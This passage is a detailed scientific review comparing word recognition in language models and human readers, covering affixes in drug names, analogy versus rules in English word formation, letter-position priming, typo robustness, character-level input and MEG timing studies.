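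In roughly layers 2 to 10, the patch had a large effect at the last token of the drug name. In later layers, the effect moved to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Copying vectors from a name with a real stem and an invented affix had much less effect. Qwen2.5 showed a similar pattern, and so did Meditron3 in the multiple-choice task.

The first location fits the earlier evidence that models assemble words at the last fragment in their early layers. But the timing is only a rough match, because the affix is at the end of the name. A patch at the last token therefore copies part of the affix directly, whether or not the model has assembled anything there.

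For affix-dependent drugs, patching from the fake name had almost as much effect as patching from the real one, while for holistic drugs the real name had more effect. The scores already implied this kind of difference. Patching also showed that information about the affix and the whole name builds up at the same position in the same layers, so the model doesn't seem to have a separate place for each.

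The researchers also trained a single direction in the model's vector space to switch the model's answer between the affix's definition and "non-existent drug". The direction worked best in layers 7 to 10. When they pushed the layer-8 vector strongly in one direction along this line, the model's answer moved towards rejection for 84% of the fake drugs it had confidently defined. Pushing the opposite way moved 76% of its confident rejections towards the definition. A random direction had almost no effect.

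Mo and colleagues describe this as control over the model's reliance on affixes. But they trained the direction on pairs of fake drug names that shared a real affix and differed only in the stem. The model accepted one name in each pair and rejected the other, so the direction may instead represent how much a name seems like that of an existing drug. That would make it similar to the distinction between words and nonwords that Kaplan and colleagues found at the last fragment.

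OLMo 3 also comes with saved copies from different stages of training, which show the order in which it learned the two kinds of knowledge. Mo and colleagues followed 50 affix-dependent and 50 holistic drugs through these copies and measured how much more strongly the model associated each name with the right class of drug than with an unrelated one. In the affix-dependent group, this difference appeared early and was almost as large for fake names as for real ones. In the holistic group, it appeared later and mostly for the real names.

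The likely reason is that an affix occurs in many names, so the model encounters "-cillin" more often during training than it does most individual penicillins. Because the groups were based on the finished model's answers, they may also differ in other ways, such as how common their affixes are.

### Rules or remembered words

A model could handle "dimicillin" with a rule that names in "-cillin" are antibiotics, or by comparing it with penicillins it remembers. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked six models for the plurals of invented nouns in four languages. Apart from BERT, an older model that almost always failed, the models were about as accurate overall as 160 native speakers. But regular plurals can't show whether a model uses a rule or a comparison, because "sottles" for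 "sottle" could come from either a rule or imitation of "bottles". Errors can reveal more. Both people and models sometimes gave "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", apparently by analogy with words like "fungus".

*Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines a pattern with more variation, the choice between "-ity" and "-ness" when English forms nouns from adjectives. Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity", as in "availability", and those in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either.

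They studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and public training text, and trained two much simpler models on adjectives and nouns from the same text. One learns rules and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other stores every example and chooses the ending $e$ with the most support from similar words. In simplified form,

$$\text{support}(e) = \sum_{w \text{ takes } e} n_w \cdot \text{similarity}(\text{new word}, w)$$

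In one version, every stored word counts once, so $n_w = 1$. In the other, $n_w$ is the number of times the word occurs in the training text.

The models differ on the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule model chooses "-ity", following a rule that words in "-tive" take that ending. The first version of the stored-word model also chooses "-ity", because 88 stored adjectives in "-lative" form a noun with "-ity" and only 27 with "-ness". But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so the second version chooses "-ness". GPT-J also chose "-ness".

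Hofmann and colleagues tested 50 invented adjectives of each type and asked 22 native speakers which noun they preferred. For "-able" and "-ish", the simple models all made the same predictions. For the two variable types, the table shows how often each model's choice matched GPT-J's and how often it matched the noun most people preferred.

| Model | GPT-J, "-ive" | GPT-J, "-ous" | People, "-ive" | People, "-ous" |
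| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules, each word counted once | 66% | 66% | 72% | 56% |
| Rules, every occurrence counted | 66% | 61% | 68% | 52% |
| Stored words, each counted once | 62% | 61% | 76% | 64% |
| Stored words, every occurrence counted | 69% | 70% | 70% | 52% |
| GPT-J | – | – | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 44% | 40% |

The stored-word model that counts every occurrence of a word matched GPT-J best, but its lead was modest. For "-ive", its lead over the closest rule model was small and not statistically significant. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. The version that counts each stored word once best matched people's choices. This suggests that people are influenced by how many different words follow a pattern, while GPT-J is influenced more by how often it has encountered particular words.

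GPT-J could still use rules for the regular types and analogy for the rest. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues measured how strongly GPT-J preferred a noun that occurs in its training text over the alternative that doesn't. In theories where a rule produces all regular forms, people don't store those forms, so their frequency shouldn't matter. But for all ten types of adjective tested, including the most regular, GPT-J's preference was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred at most 10 times. Frequency also had more influence when similar words took different endings.

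They conclude that GPT-J doesn't use rules for any of these types, which is a stronger claim than the frequency result supports. A language model learns to give common strings a higher probability, so it would prefer a common noun more strongly even if it also had a rule for forming it. The result counts against theories in which regular forms are never stored, but it is compatible with Baayen and colleagues' race model, which allows both storage and parsing.

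Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Everyone Was Right* that a model storing only examples can make predictions that look as if it had learned abstractions, so predictions alone may not show how a model represents words. They examined the vectors of six models instead. For a word such as "walk" used as a verb, they separated what all uses of "walk" share from what verbs share and from what is specific to "walk" as a verb.

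That specific part made up 10% to 25% of the total for nouns and verbs, excluding variation due to context, and was almost absent before the first layer. Small networks trained on an artificial language often developed a very small specific part even when the language had none. So models can represent particular combinations separately even if they could work them out from general patterns. But nearly all the words in this study were single tokens, so it doesn't show whether the same happens when a model assembles a word from fragments.

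### Frequent and rare words

In dual-route theories, readers retrieve frequent words whole and rely on the parts of rare ones. The drug names show a weak tendency in that direction. Among the drugs that had a signal, names that occur more often in OLMo 3's training text had higher holistic scores (rank correlation of 0.17 in the multiple-choice task and 0.19 in the open one). Affix scores fell with frequency in the multiple-choice task (−0.21) but showed no reliable trend in the open task, where stem scores fell instead (−0.22). These results aren't independent, because the three scores add up to 1 and a rise in one requires a fall in another. A correlation of 0.2 means frequency accounts for only about 4% of the variation in rank.

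*Superbizarre Is Not Superb* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that changed how the same words were split. It proposes that language models resemble a dual-route system, which works out a word's meaning from its parts only when it has no stored meaning for the whole word. For example, BERT has a single token for "stabilize". It splits "mobilize" into mob|ili|ze, but the word occurs 6,904 times in the English Wikipedia, so the model could have stored its meaning in its weights. "Templatize" never occurs there, so the model has to work out its meaning from te|mp|lat|ize.

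They trained BERT to predict properties such as whether a word came from positive or negative reviews, using either its normal tokens or splits at morpheme boundaries. The morpheme splits helped with words that occurred up to 500 times. For more frequent words, the normal tokens worked about as well or better. This pattern fits the theory better than the drug correlations do, because a bad split should matter less if the model has already stored the word.

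Mo and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between reliance on the affix and tokenization. They measured how far the tokenizer's cuts were from the boundary between stem and affix, and how many tokens it used compared with the ideal split. Neither measure correlated significantly with the affix score in any of the three models on either task. But they compared different drugs, while the BERT experiment gave the model the same words in two forms. The affix score is also a proportion, so it wouldn't change if a bad split weakened the effects of the affix and the whole name equally.

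Frequent phrases may also come to act as units. In one listening experiment, people noticed "up" faster in moderately common phrases than in either rare or very common ones, as if the very common phrases had become single items. In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in OLMo 3 and three smaller models. They trained probes to recognise the vector of "up" as a preposition and applied them to phrases such as "pick up". The more frequent the phrase, the less its "up" resembled the preposition. This could be because common phrases use "up" in a different sense, but the effect also appeared with probes trained to detect "up" inside words such as "cup".

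These results agree on the direction of the frequency effect, but they don't show that models have two routes like those proposed for readers. The race model predicts how long a person takes to recognise a word, while Mo and colleagues measured a model's answer after all its layers had run. A model passes each token through the same number of layers, so neither route can produce a faster response by finishing first. A closer comparison would test whether a common drug's class can be read from the vectors at an earlier layer than a rare drug's.

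The theory also predicts that a rare name should be easier to work out if its affix is common. This study didn't test that, because its frequency analysis counted only whole names. Taft's method could test it by comparing drugs whose names are equally common but whose affixes differ in frequency. The 384 drugs for which OLMo 3 had no signal in the multiple-choice task are another difficulty for the theory. All of them have an affix from the official list, so a reliable parts route should have helped with many of them.

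OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5 also depended on the affix for fewer drugs in the open task than in the multiple-choice task, although the names were the same. In the race model, which route wins depends on the word's frequencies and its suffix, and the reader recognises the word before answering any question about it. The scores may therefore reflect the information needed to answer a question more than how the models recognised the names.

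People and a model differed when researchers compared them on something closer to recognition, the familiarity of rare words. People rate rare words such as "precancellation" as more familiar than their frequency would suggest, apparently because they know the parts. Hofmann and colleagues compared 1,005 rare words that divide into known parts with 1,830 that don't. People found the first group more familiar, but GPT-J gave those words slightly lower probabilities. Probability is an imperfect measure of familiarity because it reflects how often a word occurs as well as whether the model has learned it. Still, a model may use an affix to infer what a rare word means without the known parts making the word more familiar.

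## Misspelled words and unusual splits

Readers can recognize a misspelled word even when its exact string of letters is new to them. They often don't notice the error, even when it slows them down, as Adelman and Trifonova note in *Orthographic codes in visual word recognition* (2026). Language models also process many misspelled words correctly, although one wrong letter can change every token in a word.

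### Letters in the wrong order

In masked priming experiments, "jugde" speeds up recognition of "judge" more than "jupte" does, an effect called transposed-letter priming. Marcet, Ros-García and colleagues (2026), in *Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable?*, measured it in 51 Spanish speakers with 240 target words. A prime in capitals appeared for 50 ms, followed by the target in lower case. The prime was the target itself, the target with two inner letters swapped, or the target with those two letters replaced. The two letters look alike in half the words, such as the P and R in "depresión", but not in the other half, such as the L and S in "expulsión". The table gives average response times.

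| The two letters | Prime is the same word | Letters swapped | Letters replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look alike | 617 ms | 621 ms | 636 ms |
| Look different | 614 ms | 618 ms | 628 ms |

People recognised words only 4 ms more slowly when the letters were swapped than when the word itself was shown, but 14 to 19 ms more slowly when the letters were replaced. The advantage of swapped over replaced letters did not differ reliably between the two sets of words. In a separate experiment, people recognised "neutral" faster after NEVTRAL (601 ms) than after NEZTRAL (608 ms), so a letter's shape affects which letter readers identify. Marcet and colleagues conclude that readers work out the order of letters after they have largely identified them, although a difference of a few milliseconds between the two sets remains possible.

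*A behavioral database for masked form priming* (Adelman, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) is the largest study of this kind. Over 1,000 people at 14 sites each completed 840 trials with 28 types of prime. This made the experiment precise enough to detect differences of about 3 ms. The table shows ten of the effects, measured against unrelated strings such as "cbhaux".

| Change to "design" | Example | Priming |
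| --- | --- | --- |
| None | design | 42.7 ms |
| Two inner letters swapped | desgin | 31.4 ms |
| First letter replaced | pesign | 29.2 ms |
| One letter inserted | desrign | 29.0 ms |
| Only one half shown | des | 25.8 ms |
| One inner letter replaced | desihn | 22.7 ms |
| Every pair of letters swapped | edisng | 16.8 ms |
| Two inner letters replaced | dewvgn | 14.9 ms |
| Halves exchanged | igndes | 8.8 ms |
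| All inner letters replaced | dzbtkn | 2.3 ms |

These results don't support a special role for a word's first and last letters, despite a popular internet message saying that people can read any scrambled word if those two letters stay in place. Replacing the first letter did less harm than replacing an inner one, and the prime "dzbtkn", which keeps both outer letters, had almost no effect. But a prime that lasts a fraction of a second may not reveal everything that matters when people read whole sentences.

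### Codes for letter position

Transposed-letter priming rules out early models of word recognition that gave each letter a fixed slot. In those models, "jugde" and "jupte" are equally similar to "judge", because each has three letters in the right slots (J, U and E).

Open-bigram models instead represent a word as the set of ordered letter pairs it contains, whether or not the letters are neighbours. "Judge" has ten such pairs: JU, JD, JG, JE, UD, UG, UE, DG, DE and GE. "Jugde" contains all of them except DG, while "jupte" contains only JU, JE and UE. The scheme also explains why priming weakens as the swapped letters get further apart. *Relative letter-position coding revisited* illustrates this with "rock". The prime "rcok" contains five of the word's six pairs, but "kocr" contains only one.

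The simplest version of this idea predicts that "desrign" should prime "design" as well as the word itself does, because it contains every pair in "design", but its effect was about 14 ms smaller. Some versions therefore count only pairs with at most two letters between them, so an added letter pushes some pairs too far apart to count. Swapping the halves of "design" gives "igndes", which contains six of the word's fifteen pairs. "Des" contains only three, yet it produced much more priming. A model could explain this if pairs that don't occur in a word count against it.

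In the overlap model, readers are uncertain about where each letter is. The G in "jugde" is in the third position, but it also provides some evidence for a G in the fourth, where "judge" has one. The effect comes from the limits of vision in this model, whereas in open-bigram models it comes from a code specific to written language. *Do Grading Gray Stimuli Help to Encode Letter Position?* reports that dozens of experiments have not produced a consensus on which explanation is right.

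Adelman and Trifonova tested the effect of repeated letters with words such as "rejects", which has two E's. When people had to decide whether the target was a word, they responded faster after "rjects", which lacks one E, than after "rejecs", which lacks the only T. It made no difference whether an added letter was a second C or a new letter. When people instead judged whether two strings were the same, repetition mattered only for added letters. One prominent model, spatial coding, predicts no effect of repetition in either task. Another predicts an effect only for added letters. So part of what looks like a code for letter position may depend on the reader's task.

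Lee, Lally and Rastle (2021) report in *Masked transposition priming effects are observed in Korean in the same–different task* that swapped letters don't produce the usual priming when Korean readers identify words, but do when they compare two strings. They suggest that Korean readers may code letters much as other readers do, but need more precise information about letter order to identify a word.

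Readers of English lose little by being flexible about letter order. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) took about 1.1 million distinct word forms from the British National Corpus and sorted the inner letters of each alphabetically. Only 1,372 forms, or about 0.12%, became identical to another, as "form" and "from" do. When they hid these words in 2.6 million sentences, the language model BERT ranked the correct word above its alternatives 96.58% of the time.

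The 0.12% figure understates how often readers meet these words, because some are very common. They occur 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in total, in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. BERT also saw the rest of the sentence spelled normally, so the test shows only that context usually distinguishes these words, not that BERT can read scrambled text.

### Image classifiers and human priming

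All the codes above start from letters that the designers have already identified for the model. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Trained to Identify Words Provide a Surprisingly Good Account*, Yin, Biscione and Bowers (2023) instead used networks that receive only pixels. They trained eleven networks designed for object recognition to classify images of 1,000 English words in varying fonts, sizes and positions. Seven were convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detectors all over an image. Four were vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and use attention to combine them.

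Yin and colleagues then gave each network images of the primes and targets from the large priming study. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity between the network's activations just before its output. To compare the results with people's, they ranked the 28 prime types by similarity and by human priming, and calculated Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked in the same order} - \text{pairs ranked in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

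The convolutional networks scored between 0.49 and 0.71, as well as or better than the letter codes and word-recognition models that psychologists built to explain priming. The vision transformers scored only 0.25 to 0.38. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.71 means the network's ordering matched the readers' for about 85% of the pairs, and 0.25 means it matched for about 63%.

Similarity between raw pixels did not correlate significantly with human priming, so simple overlap between the images doesn't explain the result. Convolutional networks trained only on photographs did much worse than those trained on words, but every convolutional network greatly underestimated the priming from half-words such as "des". Yin and colleagues warn that a network can match human data while relying on different information that happens to correlate with what people use.

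The poor result for vision transformers is weak evidence about language models. Both use attention, but a vision transformer receives an image in which "jugde" and "judge" look nearly the same, while a language model receives tokens that don't directly show this resemblance.

### Typing errors in language models

The examples that Kaplan and colleagues give for Llama 2-7B show how much a small error can change the input.

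| Error | Text | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | development | development |
| Two letters swapped | develpoment | de\|vel\|p\|oment |
| One letter missing | develoment | de\|vel\|oment |
| One letter added | develfopment | dev\|elf\|op\|ment |

None of the misspelled versions contains the original token, and one contains the unrelated string "elf". Kaplan and colleagues made similar errors in words that are normally single tokens, then repeated the embedding comparison they had used for artificial splits. At the best layer, around layer 15, the last fragment's vector was closest to the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases, compared with over 80% for artificial splits. The correct word was the closest match in at least one layer for 66% of the misspelled words, compared with 93.2% of the artificially split words.

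The gap between the two conditions reflects the wrong letters, but it may also reflect less helpful splits, since the tokenizer splits a misspelled word differently. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, controlled for the number of tokens. When an added letter turned "young" into you|neg, they also tested y|oung, which has the right letters in the same number of tokens. They then looked for neurons that were more active for the misspelled version than for either "young" or y|oung.

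The task was to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept only definitions that a model answered correctly without misspellings, then added one wrong character to the most important word in each. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 before and after they switched off the 0.5% of neurons most specific to misspellings.

| Model | Correct spelling | One error | Correct spelling, neurons off | One error, neurons off |
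| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 86% | 84% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 95% | 96% | 91% |

Larger models coped better with a single error. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. But the selected neurons don't seem to form a separate system for correcting errors, because switching them off reduced accuracy on correctly spelled definitions at least as much as on misspelled ones. Tsuji and colleagues likewise conclude that these neurons also help process ordinary text.

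The more a word's letters are scrambled, the less closely the model's vector for it matches that of the intact word. *Word Form Matters* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested three Llama models on words of at least ten letters with their inner letters scrambled. At each layer, it compared the last fragment's vector with that of the intact word, much as canonicity does. When a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, which in a ten-letter word means swapping two neighbours, the vectors became almost identical by the final layer, but the similarity reached only about 0.5 when all the inner letters were scrambled.

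Removing the surrounding words hardly changed these scores. Wang and colleagues contrast this with human readers, who rely more on context when a word's form is unclear. However, they took the human findings from earlier studies and didn't test people on the same texts. Context might also help a model answer a question about a scrambled word without making the word's vector more like the original. Tsuji and colleagues do suggest that neurons in the middle layers use wider context to correct errors, but they infer this mainly from other researchers' findings about what those layers do.

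### Words entered one character at a time

Misspelling a word changes both its letters and its tokens. Feeding a model correctly spelled text one character at a time changes only the tokens. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether models reason directly from the characters or first put the usual tokens back together.

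They compared the vector at every character with the model's input embeddings and listed the five best-matching tokens. If $T$ is the set of different tokens that the text would normally contain, and $P^{(\ell)}$ is the set of all tokens on these lists at layer $\ell$, the recovery score is

$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|T \cap P^{(\ell)}|}{|T|}$$

For example, "What is natural gas?" might normally contain five tokens: "What", "is", "natural", "gas" and the question mark. If three of them appear on the lists at layer 10, the score for that layer is 60%. Yang and colleagues report the highest score in any layer. The table gives the range for each model over four sets of multiple-choice questions.

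| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Accuracy lost with single characters | Highest recovery score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7–96.8% | 3.5–7.8 points | 95.7–96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.3–95.6% | 2.3–9.1 points | 51.1–55.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.9–88.6% | 30.8–35.8 points | 55.9–71.2% |

To test whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them from the residual stream. They took the word's row in the unembedding, $w_t$, as its direction, and subtracted that direction from the vector $h$ at each of the word's characters:

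$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, w_t\rangle\, w_t$$

If $w_t$ has length 1, this removes only the part of $h$ that points along $w_t$. They repeated the subtraction at every layer from a chosen layer to the last. Accuracy fell sharply when they started in the early layers where words first become recoverable, but barely changed when they started late. The models therefore seem to use the words early and not to rely on them at those positions afterwards. Removing an unrelated word's direction for comparison would help show how much of the drop in accuracy from starting early is specific to the word.

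Yang and colleagues also tested how the models combine characters into words by blocking attention between characters of the same word. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered recovery in all three models, and accuracy fell most when the blocking began early. In one example, they blocked attention only within "France" in a question about its capital. The probability of "Paris" fell from 99.98% to 18%, while "Rome" rose to 17% and "Berlin" to 12%. The model still recognized that the question asked for a capital, but was much less certain of the country.

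These experiments add evidence that attention assembles words in early layers, even without larger fragments to work from. When Yang and colleagues split words at random into longer fragments, word recovery progressed similarly through the layers.

### Why a higher recovery score can go with lower accuracy

Qwen recovers only about half of the words but loses little accuracy, while Llama recovers more of them and loses over 30 points. This is partly because Llama recovers only about a quarter of the words in its early layers. Most of the rest appear in the middle and late layers, by which point removing the words makes little difference to the answer. Llama's highest score in any layer therefore includes words that it recovers too late to use.

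That explains Llama's losses better than Qwen's success. Qwen's score is 86% for two-letter tokens but only 39% for those with five or more letters, which are more likely to be the words a question is about. Yet Qwen lost only 2.3 points on the easiest set of questions, which would be unlikely if it had failed to identify most of its longer words. More likely, Qwen represents many words in a form that doesn't closely match their input embeddings. A word that ranks sixth at every position also counts as missing, even if the vector contains enough information for later layers to identify it.

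The removal experiment is compatible with this explanation. Qwen2.5 7B has different vectors for a word in its input embeddings and its unembedding. The recovery score uses the input vectors, while the removal uses the unembedding vectors and still lowered accuracy. However, separate embeddings can't fully explain the low score, because two smaller Qwen models use the same vectors in both places and show weaker early recovery.

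Size doesn't explain the contrast with Llama either. Qwen2.5 3B is about as large as the Llama model but lost only 6.7 points on the easiest questions, compared with Llama's 35.8. Mistral 7B is the clearest example of the score failing to predict accuracy across model families. Its recovery is similar to Qwen2.5 7B's, but it lost 58.4 points on the same questions and finished at 25.1%, about the same as guessing among four answers.

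The score is more informative within a model family. Larger Qwen and Gemma models recover more words in early layers and lose less accuracy. The score is therefore useful for finding where words become readable in a particular model, but it doesn't measure how many words the model understood.

### Different kinds of damage

Readers and language models can both recognize a familiar word from damaged input without an exact stored match, but the same change can be small for one and large for the other. Swapping two letters in "development" leaves a reader with the same eleven letters, nine of them in their usual places. Llama 2 receives four tokens instead of one and must use what it has learned about those fragments to identify the word. Splitting a correctly spelled word into single-character tokens replaces all of the model's usual tokens but doesn't change the text a reader sees.

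A model that recovers 40% of misspelled words isn't necessarily less tolerant of wrong letters than a human reader, because part of its difficulty comes from the tokenizer. Testing the model on misspelled words split into single characters could help separate these two causes. The inputs for "judge" and "jugde" would then differ only in the order of two tokens, which is much closer to the change a reader sees. Researchers could also give the model the 28 types of prime from the human experiment in this form, and check whether the changes that weaken priming in people also make the word harder for the model to recover.

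## Processing stages in the brain and in the model

Psycholinguists have to infer the order of the steps in word recognition from response times, but brain recordings show some of that order more directly. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical activity. It is accurate to the millisecond and gives a reasonable idea of where the activity occurs. Researchers can similarly follow a language model's processing from layer to layer, so it is tempting to match the model's layers to the stages in the brain.

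### A response at about 170 milliseconds

Between 150 and 200 ms after a word, a face or another complex image appears, both sides of the brain produce a response called the M170. It comes from the underside of the brain towards the back, around the fusiform gyrus. The response on the left is stronger for letters than for other symbols, and the one on the right is stronger for faces.

Zweig and Pylkkänen (2009), in *A visual M170 effect of morphological complexity*, tested whether the M170 also depends on morphemes. Sixteen people did a lexical decision task without primes. The test words included 34 nouns with a stem and a suffix, such as "farmer", 34 that end in "er" but have no stem, such as "winter", and 34 simple nouns, such as "switch". Words in the three groups had similar lengths and frequencies. Between 150 and 170 ms, the signal over the right side of the head averaged 88.6 femtotesla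 for words like "farmer", 74.3 for words like "winter" and 75.3 for words like "switch". Response times didn't differ between the groups.

Taft and Forster's theory implies that readers strip "-er" from every word, so "winter" should have produced an M170 response like that of "farmer". It did not, which counts against the theory unless the M170 reflects only splits that leave a real stem.

The effect unexpectedly appeared on the right side of the brain, which is usually associated with faces. This may be because the left half of the visual field projects to the right side of the brain, and the stem of a suffixed word is on the left. To test this, a second experiment had ten people read prefixed verbs such as "refill", along with "reckon" and "rotate". The effect appeared on both sides in one analysis and only on the left in another, which also found no reliable difference between "refill"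 and "reckon". The second experiment therefore gives weaker support for an effect of morphemes, and it does not settle why the effect first appeared on the right.

Words like "sweater" should have been the most informative, because readers who split words by spelling alone would split "sweater" as readily as "farmer". One of the three analyses grouped "sweater" with "farmer", but the other two didn't, and Zweig and Pylkkänen call the result inconclusive.

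Later studies replaced group comparisons with a continuous measure called transition probability, which is a word's frequency divided by the frequency of its stem. If "teach" occurred 100 times in all its forms and "teacher" 20 times, the transition probability would be 0.2. In *Evidence for Early Morphological Decomposition in Visual Word Recognition*, Solomyak and Marantz (2010) found effects of letter patterns at about 130 ms and effects of morphological properties at the M170. Lewis, Solomyak and Marantz (2011) studied false splits and found that the M170 varied with the transition probability from "corn" to "corner", according to *MEG masked priming evidence for form-based decomposition of irregular verbs* (Fruchter, Stockall and Marantz, 2013). This is better evidence for an early split by spelling than the "sweater" result, because the meaning of "corner" is unrelated to "corn".

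Masked priming doesn't clearly confirm this. Fruchter and colleagues report that earlier recordings with masked primes showed no effect of morphemes until 200 to 300 ms. In their own experiment, with primes lasting 33 ms, irregular pairs such as "fell" and "fall" did affect activity in the M170 window. Cutting letters off "fell" can't produce "fall", so if the result holds, the M170 can't simply reflect a search for a stem and a suffix in the string.

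### From the parts to the whole word

Fruchter and Marantz (2015) looked for the steps that follow the split. Stockall, Manouilidou and colleagues (2019), in *Prefix Stripping Re-Re-Revisited*, describe the experiment, in which people made lexical decisions about existing English words with several morphemes. To detect the lookup of the stem, Fruchter and Marantz used the entropy of its family, which measures how evenly the family's occurrences are spread over its members:

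$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the family's occurrences that belong to word $i$. A family of four equally common words has an entropy of 2 bits, and a family in which one word accounts for nearly all occurrences has an entropy of almost 0. Family entropy affected activity in the middle temporal gyrus, on the side of the brain, from 241 to 387 ms. The frequency of the whole word affected the same region only from 431 to 500 ms.

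A third measure compared a word's frequency with the frequency expected from its parts. It affected activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, from 354 to 500 ms, which Fruchter and Marantz attribute to recombining the parts. A Greek study summarised by Stockall and colleagues found a similar order: stem frequency had an effect between 200 and 400 ms, and surface frequency after 400 ms.

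Taft's two-stage theory predicts this order, with the stem first and the frequency of the combination later. Theories in which readers reach the whole word before its morphemes are harder to reconcile with it. But a late effect of surface frequency doesn't show that readers assemble the word at that point, since they might instead be retrieving a stored whole word after first trying to recognize it through its parts. Other studies have also found different timing. Zweig and Pylkkänen cite recordings in which the frequency of short words had an effect as early as 120 to 170 ms, although they suggest that this may reflect familiarity with a word's visual form.

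Whiting, Shtyrov and Marslen-Wilson challenge the early timing for morphemes most directly, in *Real-time Functional Architecture of Visual Word Recognition*. They suspected that asking people to judge every word changes how the brain processes it, so their 16 participants only viewed words, for 100 ms each, and answered occasional memory questions. The table compares their timings with those of the studies above.

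| What affected the response | Earlier-mentioned studies | Whiting and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter patterns | about 130 ms | 155–230 ms |
| A stem and an affix | about 170 ms | 300–370 ms |
| Family of the stem | 241–387 ms | not tested |
| The whole word | 431–500 ms | 390–500 ms |

Whiting and colleagues found that between 300 and 370 ms, words with a real or apparent stem and affix ("farmer", "corner", "blinked" and the invented "ashed") produced a different response from "scandal" and "biscuit". Responses to "farmer" and "corner" did not differ until about 400 ms, when "corner" produced more activity, as if readers were correcting a false split. Between 150 and 230 ms, the study found only effects of spelling, although Stockall and colleagues cite it as evidence of decomposition in that window.

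The task explains part of the disagreement. When Whiting repeated the experiment with a lexical decision on 10% of trials, the effects of inflectional endings began at 260 ms instead of 320 ms, and the difference between words and nonwords began at 310 ms instead of 390 ms. The statistical methods probably matter too. Whiting and colleagues searched the whole recording and corrected for the number of comparisons, which can hide a small early effect, while studies of the M170 test a window chosen in advance. The order of events (spelling, then morphemes, then the whole word) is therefore better supported than any of the times.

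### Four stages in a transformer

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that language models process text in a sequence of stages. They first tested how much a model's next-token predictions changed when they deleted a layer or swapped two neighbouring ones. Deleting a layer passes the residual stream straight to the next, while a swap makes the model run its layers in an order such as 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. They repeated both tests throughout GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers.

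The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy after a layer was deleted or two were swapped, which suggests that layers don't generally depend on the exact result of the one before. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. The first layer was an exception, and deleting or moving it left the models almost unable to predict what came next. Swapping the last two layers also severely damaged predictions in Pythia, but much less so in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements to propose four stages.

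| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detokenization | Join nearby tokens into words and names | First layer is indispensable; early attention stays close to the current token |
| Feature engineering | Build up information from the context | Probes improve, but the vectors predict little about the next token |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn this information into candidate tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
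| Residual sharpening | Remove leftovers and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The deletion test provides little evidence about word assembly, because deleting the first layer gives every later layer an input unlike anything it received in training, which would do damage even in a text with no split words. In Pythia, attention and the feed-forward layer run in parallel, so the first feed-forward layer receives only the current token and can't combine fragments. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding. In Llama 2, the previous experiments showed that patching the first layer's attention output had no effect on split words. A better test would delete each early layer in turn and compare the damage to split words with the damage to the same words given as single tokens.

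They also found more specific evidence for the first stage in one attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B. They built sequences of 16 tokens, some ending in a word of four fragments. In those sequences, the head made the word's last fragment attend most strongly to its first. It did nothing similar in the other sequences.

Busigin and Pinter later tested this stage more directly by measuring whether the model had assembled a particular word. They place word assembly in the first 6–30% of layers across their twelve models, which supports putting it first in the sequence. It also overlaps with the next stage. In the models with learned positions, such as GPT-2, the feed-forward outputs that mattered most for assembling a word were around the middle of the network, where Lad and colleagues would expect feature engineering. Lad and colleagues had warned that the boundaries are fuzzy, that several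 stages can run at once and that particular kinds of token may be processed differently. With those allowances, the scheme usefully describes an average model but makes few predictions that an experiment on a single word could refute.

### Why the depth estimates disagree

Even for one model, Llama 2-7B, estimates of the layer at which it "has" a word range from 2 to 15. Busigin and Pinter obtained the lowest estimate by patching, and Kaplan and colleagues obtained the others with three methods.

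| Method | Layer | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patching, two fragments | 2 | Later layers can finish the word from this vector |
| Patching, three to six fragments | 5–6 | The same |
| Repeating the word in a new prompt | 5–7 | A second run can spell the word from this vector |
| Telling words from nonwords | 13 | Vectors of real words have something in common |
| Nearest input embedding | about 15 | The vector resembles the word's own embedding |

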